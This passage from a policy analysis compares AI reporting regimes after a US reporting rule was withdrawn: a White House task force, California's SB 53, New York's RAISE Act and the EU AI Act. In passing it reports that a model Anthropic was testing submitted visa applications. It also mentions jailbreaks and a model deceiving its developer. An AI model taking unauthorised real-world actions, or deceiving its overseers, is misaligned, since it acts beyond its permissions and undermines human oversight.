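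Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of following up on the accord. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on October 15. It has 120 days from then, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

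The task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, citing a State Department spokesman). Its leaders then warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is building a reporting system to warn the government early of problems such as hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

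This could become the closest federal replacement for the reporting rule. It would be better in one way, because under the rule BIS might have waited months for the next quarterly notice before hearing about an accident. But the task force did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting, and companies can't tell whether a notification is "delayed" until someone publishes a deadline.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

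Commerce still has a center for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which succeeded Biden's AI Safety Institute. Under Trump's June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and Commerce has only an advisory role.

The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In 2026, the administration fired the center's director within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent agency now runs it as well. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

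In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement might bring the center more attention and money.

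The center was never strongly independent, because the commerce secretary also works for the president. Publishing its findings was their main protection from political pressure, since outside researchers could notice if a result looked wrong.

### The dispute over secrecy

The public knows little about how the June review of new models works. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the administration in federal court in Washington for failing to hand over information about the review. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes a description of it as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The suit does not concern the withdrawal of the reporting rule. If the watchdog wins, the records could show which companies submitted models and what officials asked of them, but companies would have no new duty to report.

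The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Detailed results of hacking tests could help attackers, and companies want to protect their designs. But these reasons don't justify hiding which models qualify, how long a review lasts, or what happens if a model does badly. Officials could publish that procedure without revealing any test questions.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS proposed. Later stages of training count toward the total under SB 53, whereas BIS had left that question open.

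The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates. Such a company has to:

- publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, review it every year, and publish any significant changes within 30 days;
- publish a report when it releases a new model, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks and of any part outside evaluators played;
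- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The third duty is the closest current equivalent of BIS's quarterly reports. Companies send these confidential summaries to an office better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. They may redact trade secrets and security details from the published documents, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why.

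Developers below the revenue limit must still publish basic facts about a new model, and developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a model without triggering a report. Anthropic's visa applications probably wouldn't have counted either, unless the model had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

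California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The state's law also protects employees who warn about risks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, 2025). Several supporters of the BIS proposal had asked for similar protection.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. Alex Bores, Leading the Future's best-known target, was one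 of the act's sponsors.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it. In its guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins, so the notice may arrive before or early in the run.

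American companies that plan to sell a model in Europe therefore have to tell the European Commission about large training runs that they don't have to report to the US government.

Developers of these models also have to test them for dangerous behavior, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The act leaves many details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories of its safety chapter promise to give the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it, with a short extension in some cases. They have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it complies with the act.

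The duties apply only if a company places its model on the European market. A model that a company uses only internally, or supplies only to the US government, can fall outside them.

### The effort to override state laws

Congress declined twice in 2025 to block states from regulating AI. In December, the same month BIS withdrew the reporting rule, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome.

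Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. So the administration was open to some federal reporting rules, at least if they displaced stricter ones. It is doubtful that the commission, which regulates communications, has the power to adopt one.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down as unconstitutional, but it would need better grounds than the president's policy preferences. The law professor Olivier Sylvain, whom the NYU center cites, may therefore go too far in arguing that federal agencies can't challenge lawfully enacted state rules without a mandate from Congress. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* presents the June 2026 order as building on the December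 one, but nothing in the June order overrides state law.

If the administration succeeded against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the United States would lose its only general reporting requirements for the largest models. The NYU center agrees that fifty different sets of state rules are hard for companies to follow, but objects that the administration has offered nothing to replace them.

### The four kinds of information compared

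This table shows what has become of the main information that BIS wanted. New York's law will add to the California entries from January.

| Information | Who receives it now | Compulsory? | When it is due | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | European Commission, for models above 10^25 operations intended for the EU market | Yes | Within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold | Not the notice, but the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk |
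| Computing clusters | Nobody, under any of these arrangements | No | No deadline | Only through company announcements and outside estimates |
| Security of model weights | The public, under SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| Security of model weights | European Commission | Yes | By release, for companies following the code | Mostly not |
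| Red-team results | The public, under SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | At or before release | Yes, in summary |
| Red-team results | European Commission | Yes | By release, for companies following the code | Mostly not |
| Red-team results | US government, which can run its own tests | No | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |

The clearest loss is information about computing clusters. Researchers can estimate the size of a large data center from satellite images and building permits, but they can't easily tell who is renting the chips inside or what for. An official who wants to know which companies could train a very large model next year has to rely on such estimates, ask the companies, or use intelligence sources.

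The public has gained the most, because BIS would have kept the companies' answers confidential, while SB 53 lets anyone read each large developer's safety framework and compare it with what the company does.

### Whether the government now has more than the rule offered

The government may well have more information about the best-known companies' finished models. Government experts who can use a model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's account, and they might find dangerous abilities that the developer missed. Commerce has also shown that it can remove a model from the market. A defender of the current system could add that the six signatories of the September accord include most of the leading American developers, so a general reporting duty would bring in few others.

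This argument holds only if the companies are submitting their models and the government is testing them well. Outsiders can't check either because the review is secret.

The current system also gives officials much less information about companies they aren't watching. Suppose a startup with little revenue uses rented chips to train a model above 10^26 operations. Under the withdrawn rule, BIS would have heard about the run before it began. Now the startup has no duty to tell the federal government anything. California requires only basic facts when the startup releases the model, and the EU requires notice only if the startup plans to offer it there. If the startup keeps the model for its own use, officials might not learn that it exists.

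Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. A reporting requirement would not achieve all that, but it would apply to a company whether or not its leaders had signed an accord or got along with the president.

A published rule also protects companies by letting them find out in advance what officials may demand. Thierer, who generally wants less regulation, complains that Anthropic lacked this protection. The BIS proposal would have provided it only in part, because BIS could choose its questions, and an official with a grudge could have sent one company much harder questions than another.

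The government could both test models before release and require every developer above a threshold to report its plans. In the June order, Trump ruled out using the voluntary review as a basis for licensing, preclearance or permits. A reporting requirement is none of these, so BIS could propose one again without contradicting the order.
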